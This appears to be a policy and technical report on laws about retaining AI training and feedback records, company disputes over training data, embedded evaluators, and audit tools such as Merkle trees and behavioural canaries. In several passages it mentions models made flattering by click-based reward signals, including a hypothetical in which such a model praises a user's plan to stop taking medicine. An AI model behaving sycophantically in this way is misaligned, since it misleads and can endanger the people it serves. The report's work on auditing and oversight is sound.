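Laws in the EU, California and, from January 2027, New York require developers to document their models or safety measures and to keep some of these documents for up to ten years. They rarely require anyone to keep the feedback itself. The clearest exception is a California rule about hiring software, which binds employers. A developer can choose whether to set a minimum retention period in its contract with a labelling company.

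### Documentation of general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their own products. The European Commission enforces the duties through its AI Office.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to write technical documentation of a model's training, testing and evaluation, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Developers who release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from these requirements, unless the model is among the most advanced. All developers must publish a summary of the content they trained on.

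*Annex XI* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the independent site artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the minimum contents of the documentation. The developer must describe the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". It must also give the type and provenance of the data and explain how it selected and filtered them. For the most advanced models, the developer must also describe in detail any measures for alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends) and fine-tuning. Because these items only describe the data, a developer could provide all of them and then delete every preference comparison.

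Neither Article 53 nor Annex XI sets a retention period for the documentation. But Article 54 requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market. The Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. Under its transparency chapter, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories update the documentation when relevant facts change and keep the earlier versions for the same ten years. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is the most prominent developer that hasn't signed.

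These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, before these duties applied, so no EU rule required it to have this documentation ready when users started complaining.

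### What a completed form would tell an investigator

Signatories can use the Code's *Model Documentation Form*, which covers much of the same information as a datasheet. The recommended lengths for seven of its entries on training and data total 2,000 words. The entry closest to the annotators' work, "How data was obtained and selected", has a recommended length of 300 words. This entry covers the methods and resources used to annotate data and the models used to generate synthetic data, but also the web pages, books and code that make up nearly all of the training text.

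Suppose the developer in the invented case of the tenant fills in this entry for version 5.3. The part about feedback might read:

> We collected about 400,000 comparisons between pairs of answers from earlier versions of the model. Paid annotators recruited by an outside company chose the better answer, following written instructions that emphasised accuracy and directness. Some prompts came from conversations that users had rated. We removed low-quality comparisons and adjusted the balance of topics.

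This entry is honest and gives more detail than it has to. An investigator who wants to know why the chatbot stopped mentioning eviction would learn that paid people made the comparisons, that user ratings affected the choice of prompts, and that the instructions favoured directness, which is a useful lead. But the investigator would need the answers themselves to tell whether annotators had preferred those without legal warnings. The phrase "adjusted the balance of topics" doesn't reveal that housing questions counted twice. The entry also doesn't mention that version 7 of the instructions left out warnings altogether, though whoever wrote it may not have known.

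The "Decision rationale" part of the form could also help. In it, the developer explains how and why it made its main design choices in training, with a recommended length of 200 words. If the company considered directness a main design choice, its reason would appear there. Earlier versions of the form may help even more. If "thoroughness" appeared in the entry for version 5.2 and "directness" in the one for 5.3, the investigator could date the change in policy to within one release. However, the developer decides which changes are relevant enough to record, and it might not consider new annotator instructions relevant enough.

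The form's entry for the amount of data is nearly useless for feedback. Developers give the AI Office the number of data points to at least two significant figures. The form's example is 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, which at that precision is rounded to the nearest trillion. If each comparison has 2,500 tokens, 400,000 comparisons total a billion tokens, a thousandth of that rounding step. The developer could collect ten times as many comparisons, or none, without changing the figure. A separate count for each stage of training would solve this, but the form doesn't require one.

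The form also records less about provenance than an audit needs. It has six boxes, for web crawling, private datasets from third parties, user data, public datasets, synthetic data and other sources. A developer could tick several of them for the comparison about the tenant's rent, because a user asked the question, a model wrote the answers and a paid annotator judged them. The boxes can't show that all three contributed to the same record.

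In the form's sample description of training, a model is "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs" (ten passes through the data) to make it more useful and align it with human values. A similar description of GPT-4o would have been true both before and after OpenAI added its reward signal based on thumbs-up clicks.

Companies that build products on a model receive the provenance boxes and the description of how the developer processed the data, but not the entries on annotation, the training process or the reasons for design choices. The authorities can obtain all of these, but they have to ask, state a purpose and limit the request to items they strictly need.

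### Serious incidents and safety records

The Code has a further chapter for models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a statement accompanying artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the people who led the drafting say they had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind.

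According to one of the chapter's recitals, which set out the reasons for its rules, companies can't document an incident only in retrospect because the information leading up to it is often scattered and may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they find out. The goblin inquiry illustrates the problem, since OpenAI didn't begin it in earnest until months after the first signs.

The commitments that follow are narrower than the recital. Under Commitment 9, signatories track, document and report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health, a major cybersecurity breach or disruption to critical infrastructure. A first report is due between two and fifteen days after the company learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm. It covers:

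- the dates, the harm and the people affected
- the chain of events and the model involved
- the material available on the model's part in the incident
- the company's response, and anything it recommends the authorities do

The company updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Only the final report has to include a root cause analysis and any related patterns, such as near misses, that the company found while monitoring the model. The analysis describes the harmful outputs and the factors that contributed to them, "including the inputs used and any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations".

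The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a company must cover at least the inputs and the failed safeguards. It isn't obvious that the company must also cover the model's training. Suppose a flattering model encourages a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and the user becomes seriously ill. The company could report that the user described the plan, the model praised it and a safety filter missed the exchange. A better analysis would add that a reward signal built from users' clicks had made the model more agreeable, and an official could reasonably insist that the company report this as a contributing factor. But the company would need the signal's weight and the scored rollouts to establish it, and Commitment 9 doesn't require companies to keep either before an incident.

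Under Commitment 9, signatories keep documentation of "all relevant information gathered" for at least five years from the incident or the date of the documentation, whichever is later. If a company retrieves 2,000 comparisons to write its root cause analysis, there is a good argument that it must keep what it found in them for five years. The requirement doesn't cover comparisons the company deleted a month before the incident, since it can no longer gather them. Unlike a legal hold, the commitment also doesn't require companies to stop routine deletion during an investigation. Companies report what they know and note what information they don't yet have.

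Most of the faults described earlier would not have qualified as serious incidents anyway. The goblin fault caused no serious harm, and Google's penalty on written reasoning affected a training run that never became a product. GPT-4o's flattery would have counted only if OpenAI had established, or had good reason to suspect, that it led to one of the listed harms.

Commitment 10 requires signatories to keep a detailed description of the model's architecture, how it fits into larger systems, the evaluations they ran and their results, and their safety mitigations. They must keep it for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, whether or not an incident occurs. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* summarises this as a duty to retain "detailed records", which overstates it, because the measure calls for descriptions. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is one such mitigation,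 so a signatory would have to describe it. The description could be accurate without revealing that other training data, like the preference pairs in Dolci, had weakened the refusals.

The same commitment covers the company's "key decisions" in assessing and reducing systemic risk, and its reasons for choosing unusual methods. A memo about lowering the weight of a safety signal would probably be covered. The ten-year period appears earlier in the text, though, and seems not to apply to these records. The company doesn't need to store the material in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks.

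### What the AI Office can demand

A weak duty to keep records would matter less if officials could collect the records soon after a model's release. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover and, in extreme cases, withdrawal of a model from the market. It describes informal technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice".

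Article 91 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission the broadest power to obtain records. The Commission may request the documentation that developers have to write, or "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. That phrase is broad enough to include preference comparisons, reward weights and annotator instructions. An official who doubted a developer's description of its annotation could check it by requesting the instructions and a sample of the labels. A request for all 400,000 comparisons to find out why a chatbot stopped mentioning eviction would be harder to justify, because the Act doesn't require a chatbot to mention eviction.

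Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, when the information it has obtained is insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says the Commission may demand access to the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that runs it, and the means to inspect and change its internal state. This access may match or exceed what the developer's own employees have.

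The list doesn't mention training data. If employees can search the feedback database, officials might argue that "all levels of access granted to employees" extends to it. The company could reply that the regulation covers access to the model, and that a database of comparisons isn't part of the model. The rest of the Act gives that reply some support. For high-risk systems, discussed below, the European Commission's *Article 74* expressly grants authorities full access to the "training, validation and testing data sets", but the Act has no such rule for general-purpose models. Even so, officials could probably use Article 91 to get most of the raw records they could show they needed.

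Both powers apply only to records the company still has. A developer that deleted its comparisons on schedule before receiving a request could truthfully say they no longer exist. It could be fined for giving incomplete or misleading information, but not for the deletion.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the AI Office a new power to stop deletions. The Office can make an operator "retain all data and documents" considered necessary to assess its compliance. The power covers AI systems rather than models, and applies mainly where one company develops both. OpenAI makes both GPT and ChatGPT, so ChatGPT appears to be covered. A start-up's chatbot built on GPT would not be, unless it belonged to a very large online platform or search engine. This is the closest power in the Act to the order that made OpenAI keep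 its users' deleted chats.

Under the Omnibus, officials may use information they collect under these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. This should reassure a company that fears a regulator will pass its annotators' candid remarks to an opponent in court, though the opponent could presumably still request them from the company directly.

It is uncertain how often the AI Office will use any of this. Christoph describes the unit in charge of the most advanced models as small, and notes that companies outside the Code can expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information than signatories. The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Each step in an investigation restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in the EU's court. Google deletes reviewed feedback after at most three years, so evidence that would settle a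 case, possibly in the company's favour, could be gone while the case is still open.

### High-risk systems

The Act's stricter rules apply to AI systems used for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, and to those that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Developers of these high-risk systems must keep two kinds of record.

The first is technical documentation, which Article 11 requires. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* makes developers keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents, which go further than those for general-purpose models. They include datasheets on the training data and its provenance, and the procedures for labelling and cleaning the data. They also include "test logs and all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible. A signed test log is a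 record made at the time, and an auditor could use it to find out which faults the developer looked for before release. For the labels, the developer again keeps only a description of the procedure.

The second kind is a log of the system in use. *Article 12*, as reproduced on Artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon, requires developers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

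Suppose a hiring tool rejects an applicant in January 2028, and the applicant complains that September. The developer may have deleted the log in July. If the tool went on sale that January, the developer would keep the technical documentation until 2038. An investigator could read how the developer had its training examples labelled, but might be unable to find out what the tool concluded about this applicant. Even with the log, the investigator could see what the tool did but not which labels had taught it to do that.

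Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives authorities a right of access to the training data of high-risk systems, which is stronger than any right of access the AI Office has for general-purpose models. But the documents, certificates and decisions that Article 18 requires developers to keep don't include training data. Developers therefore have no express duty to keep the data that authorities have a right to see. A careful company might keep it anyway, because it would find it hard to defend how the data was labelled if it had deleted the labels.

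A small company might also build the tool on a general-purpose model that another developer has already trained with hundreds of thousands of preference comparisons. Under the form, the small company doesn't receive the entry on annotation, so it can't describe those labels in its own documentation. The national authority would have to request that entry from the model's developer through the AI Office, which the form expressly allows.

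None of these duties for high-risk systems has started yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether another round of fine-tuning on fresh feedback would count as a significant design change.

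### California and New York

California regulates the same subjects as the EU, but in separate laws. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks.

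Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the law doesn't require developers to keep a record of the feedback used in them. Its retention rule applies to redacted documents. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. For example, a company that redacts a paragraph about how it trained a model to refuse requests for weapons must keep the original paragraph, but not the training examples.

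SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Unlike the EU Code, SB 53 does not require a root cause analysis, so developers have less reason to go back to the training records when they report an incident.

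AB 2013, which took effect the same day, covers training data and applies to many more developers. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a summary of the datasets used to train it, and the law counts fine-tuning as training. For labelled data, the summary must state the types of labels. A developer with 400,000 preference comparisons could probably satisfy this by writing that annotators marked one answer in each pair as better. The developer must post the summary before releasing a system or substantially modifying it, which includes retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes performance. AB 2013 sets no retention period and doesn't require developers to leave old summaries online, so an investigator who wants to compare two versions may have to rely on copies other people saved.

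The California rule that comes closest to covering feedback records applies to employment, not frontier models. Since October 2025, the state's Civil Rights Council has required employers and other covered bodies, such as employment agencies, to keep data from automated decision systems for four years after the record is made or the employment decision is taken, whichever is later. This includes the system's inputs and results, as well as data used to develop or customise the system for a particular employer.

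That last category could include raw judgments. Suppose a supermarket chain has its recruiters rate 5,000 summaries of job applications, and a vendor fine-tunes a model on the ratings. Because the ratings helped customise the system for one employer, the chain would apparently have to keep them for four years. An auditor could then check whether the recruiters had marked down applicants with career gaps, which a description of the labelling would be unlikely to mention. The rule would not cover the comparisons the model's original developer used to make it a good chatbot, since nobody collected those for the supermarket. The rule also shows that a legislator or regulator can require people to keep the underlying data for a fixed time without waiting for an incident. Keeping this data is a much smaller task than it would be for a general chatbot, though, and the people affected are easier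 to identify.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. That period suits audits because a fault can appear late in a long deployment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, appears to follow California's five-year rule for redacted material and to have dropped the longer period for test records. It sets a shorter deadline than SB 53 for reporting a safety incident, at 72 hours.

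Even the original bill would have covered only tests of the finished model, not the training feedback. Federal law doesn't require developers to keep that feedback either. None of the frontier AI bills introduced in Congress in 2026 had become law by early December.

### Duties and periods compared

| Duty | What has to be kept | Minimum period | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, transparency chapter (signatories) | Each version of the model documentation | 10 years after the model goes on the market | AI Office and national authorities on request; companies building on the model see some entries |
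| EU Code, Commitment 9 (signatories with the most advanced models) | Documentation of information gathered about serious incidents | 5 years from the incident or the documentation, whichever is later | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code, Commitment 10 (the same signatories) | Descriptions of the architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations | 10 years after the model goes on the market | AI Office on request |
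| EU Digital Omnibus, retention order (mainly companies that make both model and product) | Any data and documents the AI Office considers necessary | None fixed in the article | AI Office and experts it appoints |
| EU Articles 11 and 18 (high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028) | Technical documentation, including labelling procedures and signed test reports | 10 years after the system goes on the market | The authority supervising the system |
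| EU Articles 12 and 19 (high-risk systems, same dates) | Automatic logs of use | 6 months | The authority supervising the system, on a reasoned request |
| California SB 53 (frontier developers) | Unredacted versions of published safety documents | 5 years | No general right of access; the Attorney General enforces the law |
| California AB 2013 (developers of generative AI) | A published summary of the training data | None | Anyone, while it is online |
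| California employment rules (employers and other covered bodies) | Data from automated decision systems, including data used to customise them | 4 years | The state's Civil Rights Department when it investigates, and the parties to a lawsuit |
| New York RAISE Act (large frontier developers, from January 2027) | Unredacted versions of published safety documents | Apparently 5 years | State officials enforcing the Act |

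## Letting outsiders check a company's training records

In September 2026, two AI companies announced discoveries closely related to unpublished work that outside researchers had entered into those companies' tools. The researchers wanted to know whether their work had influenced the results. The answer depended partly on training records that only the companies could see.

### Buckmaster and OpenAI

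Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent almost a year working on the equations of fluid flow. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex heavily, according to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). On 15 August they showed that in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a smooth outside force can drive a fluid's speed to infinity. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that the same can happen in the harder Navier–Stokes equations, also with a smooth outside force. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that Buckmaster found this suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach.

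Buckmaster had been putting all the drafts into Codex. He asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them, and was told that it did not look up user data. When he asked again about training, he got no answer. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the drafts, and he has called for an independent investigation.

OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two famous problems prompted it to try its newest model on all the open ones. It says that neither its researchers nor its AI agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the two sets of proofs differ significantly. But it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The next day, in a statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a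 Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the company said it was impossible for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training.

Those two months include the August breakthrough but not most of the year's work. OpenAI may have been able to speak so firmly about them because its training data had a cut-off date. If so, the same records should show what happened to the older prompts.

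Another mathematician, Thom, had already complained of a partial answer from OpenAI. Notebookcheck reports that Thom had worked on a related problem in ChatGPT for months. Thom asked OpenAI whether those chats had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while writing its proof. OpenAI replied that this "did not happen", which Thom took to answer only the second question.

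### The Copenhagen researchers and Anthropic

Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

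Anthropic said that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times. Anthropic's consumer terms let it train on chats when the user agrees, so the first statement presumably refers to the model or the accounts in question. A list of that model's training data, with the source of each item, could confirm that statement.

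### What the records could settle

| Question | Record that would help | Would it settle the matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Did an employee open the sessions? | The log of access to users' content | Yes, if the log is complete |
| Did the sessions enter training? | The account's settings, and the training data with its provenance | Usually, though a paraphrase could escape a search |
| Did people steer the agents? | The agents' prompts and messages | Only for written guidance |
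| Did the sessions make the discovery possible? | The training data, as a starting point for an experiment | No |
| Who deserves the credit? | The dates of drafts, prompts and results | No |

Buckmaster's account type would be quick to check. OpenAI may train on personal ChatGPT and Codex content unless the user opts out, but it excludes business accounts by default (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*). Live Science couldn't establish whether the account was personal or business.

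If the account allowed training, the next step would be to look for the drafts in the training data. De-identification makes this harder, because OpenAI can no longer look them up by account. Buckmaster could instead supply distinctive passages for a text search. That would find a copied lemma, but probably not a model-written summary of it or an answer that an earlier model had learned from it.

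Finding the passages would show that the model had trained on them, but wouldn't show that it needed them to find a proof. To test that, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the drafts and see whether the agents still found one. OpenAI estimated that an effort like the original search would cost a customer $15 million, not including any retraining. A single failure could also be bad luck.

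An investigator could learn more, for less money, from the agents' own records. The work on Navier–Stokes produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. At 4 bytes per token, that is 520 gigabytes, which would cost about $10 a month to store at the prices quoted earlier. An investigator could look for the first mention of a smooth force and see whether it came from a person or an agent. OpenAI says it offered the pair a look at all its prompts. The resemblance has innocent explanations too. OpenAI had given separate groups of agents different versions of the problem, and two of the four official versions allow an outside force. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which may have included published papers by the two mathematicians who developed the approach.

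Training records would not show what people told each other. Buckmaster also questioned whether OpenAI had raced down a research direction it learned about from the pair's work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), but a colleague could have passed on that direction in conversation. The records also would not resolve the dispute over authorship, in which OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denies trying to strip Alpöge of credit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

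### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders who simply ask for records may not get them. In August 2026 the US congressman Greg Casar asked OpenAI for logs of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. OpenAI did not include the logs in its reply and instead referred him to its own publications and to assessments by two outside research groups, according to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). Incident logs are usually less sensitive than training records.

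Since the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI have both given some outsiders internal access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

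| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor publishes independently |
| What the company can hold back | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
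| Feedback and reward records | Possibly included, as part of "training pipelines and processes" | Depends on the agreed scope |

In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) stresses the absence of a veto. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

It is unclear whether any of these evaluators can open the feedback records. The phrase in the table comes from a pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which SE Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Amodei promised that evaluators would help assess how models are trained as well as the finished models. Anthropic also cites training information as an example of what it wants evaluators to see because it can't publish it. But an evaluator could assess a training pipeline by reading a description of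 it and interviewing the engineers, without searching any preference comparisons. Evaluators with employee-like access could search the feedback database only if ordinary employees can.

Two of OpenAI's assessors, Goodfire and Apollo Research, have already published methods that need training records. It would be a waste to give them only the finished model, particularly since the only team that failed Anthropic's blind auditing game was the one without training data.

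METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic relied on documentation. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw a version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report with five passages that the public version left out. It also saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark the conclusions that depend on evidence the public can't see, so that readers know which ones they have to take on trust.

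A later review shows that an outsider can add information just by comparing two documents. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public learned about the difference but couldn't redo the calculation. A finding about feedback would raise the same difficulty. If METR reported that a reward signal had encouraged flattery but Anthropic redacted the signal's weight, readers couldn't check the conclusion against that number.

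SE Gyges doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all, because METR has too few staff, has social ties to AI companies' employees, and keeps its access only as long as Anthropic allows. The last problem is the most serious for records, because an embedded evaluator needs the company's goodwill to get a dataset the company would rather not share, while the EU's AI Office can demand documents by law. The social ties matter less when a second evaluator can check the records. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly says in EconoTimes' report that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

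Evaluators also need employees to explain what they find. By its own account, OpenAI has no document explaining every field in its conversation logs, so an employee would have to tell an assessor what a column meant. But in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with the evaluator METR, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The three dispute OpenAI's account, and OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Whoever is right, an engineer who has read the news may hesitate to tell an assessor that a reward weight looks odd. A written rule on what employees may tell evaluators, agreed before the evaluators arrive, would help.

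### Showing that nobody has changed a record

Six people can't read millions of records, and they see only what the database contains on the day they look. A company could have altered a few embarrassing labels the week before. The company can rule this out by using hashes, short codes that show whether a text matches an earlier one. A common type is always 32 bytes long, and changing a single character of the text gives a completely different hash.

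The simplest approach would be to hash every record and give an evaluator the list. With 10 million records, the list takes up 320 megabytes, and anyone checking a single record would need a trustworthy copy of it. A Merkle tree reduces the whole list to one hash. With four records, it works like this:

1. The company hashes each record to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so h₁ and h₂ give h₁₂, and h₃ and h₄ give h₃₄.
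3. It hashes h₁₂ and h₃₄ together to get the root.
4. It publishes the root, or gives it to several outsiders, with the date.

Suppose record 3 is annotator 0417's judgment about the rent question, a 5 out of 8 for the shorter answer. To prove later that the record is unchanged, the company gives the auditor the record, h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor hashes the record to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines that with h₁₂. If the result matches the published root, this is the record the company had on that date. If someone changed the 5 to a 4, the result won't match. The auditor never sees the other three records.

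Each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Twenty-three levels hold about 8.4 million and 24 hold about 16.8 million, so 10 million records need 24. The auditor needs one hash for each level:

24 hashes × 32 bytes = 768 bytes.

The proof is shorter than most emails. The whole tree is about 640 megabytes and would cost around a cent a month to store. As the log grows, the company can publish a new root every day, with a similarly short proof that it has only added records since the previous root. Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind to check websites' security certificates.

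A root that the company calculates after a complaint shows only that nobody has changed the records since the complaint. OWASP's standard leaves this gap open. The company also has to give everyone the same root, or it could keep two versions of the log and show each to a different auditor.

### Deleting the text but keeping the hash

When the tenant asks the company to erase the conversation about the boiler, the company can delete the text and keep its hash in the tree. An auditor can still verify every other record against the old root. The auditor can also see that a record existed on 20 March and that its text is now missing, and a note can give the reason.

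The hash could still reveal a short text. If a field contains only a phone number, someone could hash every possible phone number until one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random number, called a salt, to the text before hashing it, and to delete the salt along with the text so that nobody can test guesses afterwards. If no salt was used, a privacy regulator could reasonably treat the hash as personal data.

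The company should also hash the conversation separately from the judgment, the date and the version of the instructions, and combine those hashes into one for the record. After the conversation is erased, an auditor could still verify that annotator 0417 gave the shorter answer 5 out of 8 under version 7. If the whole record had only a single hash, nobody could verify the remaining fields once the conversation was deleted.

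The tree can't show that the log was complete or accurate. If the company never entered the judgments of 20 March, or entered them wrongly, every proof would still verify. An auditor can compare the log with something the company doesn't control, such as the labelling firm's invoices. If the firm billed for 400,000 comparisons and the log contains 380,000, the missing 20,000 need to be explained.

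Buckmaster would need the opposite proof, that a training set did not include his sessions. If the company sorts the records by account code, and an evaluator has checked that they are in order, it can prove this by showing two neighbouring records with codes on either side of his. The proofs for those two records take up 1,536 bytes in total. But this works only if the codes remain in the records after de-identification and the list contains everything the company used in training.

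### Proving which data trained a model

A company could keep a perfect log of 10 million comparisons but train its model on only 9 million of them, plus a million that aren't in the log. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check whether a model's final weights came from training on the listed data.

In one approach, described in *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the developer saves copies of the model throughout training and records which data it used between one copy and the next. A verifier repeats the training for a few of these intervals and checks whether each result matches the next saved copy. Different chips give slightly different results, so the verifier has to accept a near match. Later researchers found ways to forge records that fall within that margin.

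*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added a check that takes less computation. A model usually does slightly better on examples it has just trained on, and this advantage then fades. A verifier with the saved copies of the model can look for the advantage on the data the developer claims to have used. If it is missing, the developer probably used something else. The method also requires the developer to commit in advance to the random numbers that determine the order of the data, which makes it harder to choose a convenient order afterwards.

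Neither check easily finds a small secret addition. A verifier who repeats 50 of a training run's 1,000 segments has about a 40% chance of catching at least one altered segment if there are ten, but only a 5% chance if there is one. A year of somebody's mathematical drafts could easily fit into one segment.

Reinforcement learning makes the checks harder because the model generates its own training data during training. To repeat a segment of training, a verifier needs the stored rollouts, their scores and the scoring setup. Rescoring the rollouts may not give the same numbers, as Yorke's reruns showed. The records needed to prove how training went are therefore much the same as those useful for explaining a fault.

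All of this requires the verifier to see the weights and the data. Zero-knowledge proofs can avoid that by showing that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs, but producing them takes a lot of computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports that proving one training step took about 15 minutes for an image model with 10 million parameters, which is tiny compared with a modern chatbot.

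### Behavioural canaries

An outsider without access to a company's training records can still run an experiment on its service. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) tested a way to find out whether a company trains on documents its users upload after promising not to.

Suppose an auditor uploads hundreds of reports that each contain a rare marker. The auditor asks a question about each one and tells the model to start its answer with an odd signature, such as a string of capital letters, whenever the marker appears. Answers with the signature get better ratings than answers without it. If the company trains on the question, answer and rating but leaves out the document, the model can't learn to connect the marker with the signature. When the document is included, the reward model learns to prefer the signature if the marker is present, and the chatbot picks up some of that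 preference.

The auditor later gives the released model new documents, each with and without the marker, and calculates

s = average of [log p(signature, with marker) − log p(signature, without marker)]

where p is the probability that the model gives to the signature. A score near zero means that the marker makes no difference.

Chen and colleagues trained 100 small models to answer questions about documents and another 100 to summarise meetings. They trained half the models with the documents and half without, and the planted examples made up 1% of the data. The offending models typically scored 0.08 on the first task and 0.12 on the second, which means the marker made the signature only about 8% and 13% more likely, respectively. The reward models had learned a much stronger preference, and about a fifth of it carried over to the finished models.

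| | Questions about documents | Meeting summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Offending models caught, with at most 10% false alarms | 67% | 60% |
| Ability to tell the two groups apart (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.756 | 0.762 |

The older method of planting random text and checking whether the model has memorised it scored 0.54, barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning changes how a model behaves without making it memorise much, so testing behaviour makes sense. The planted examples didn't noticeably harm the models' performance.

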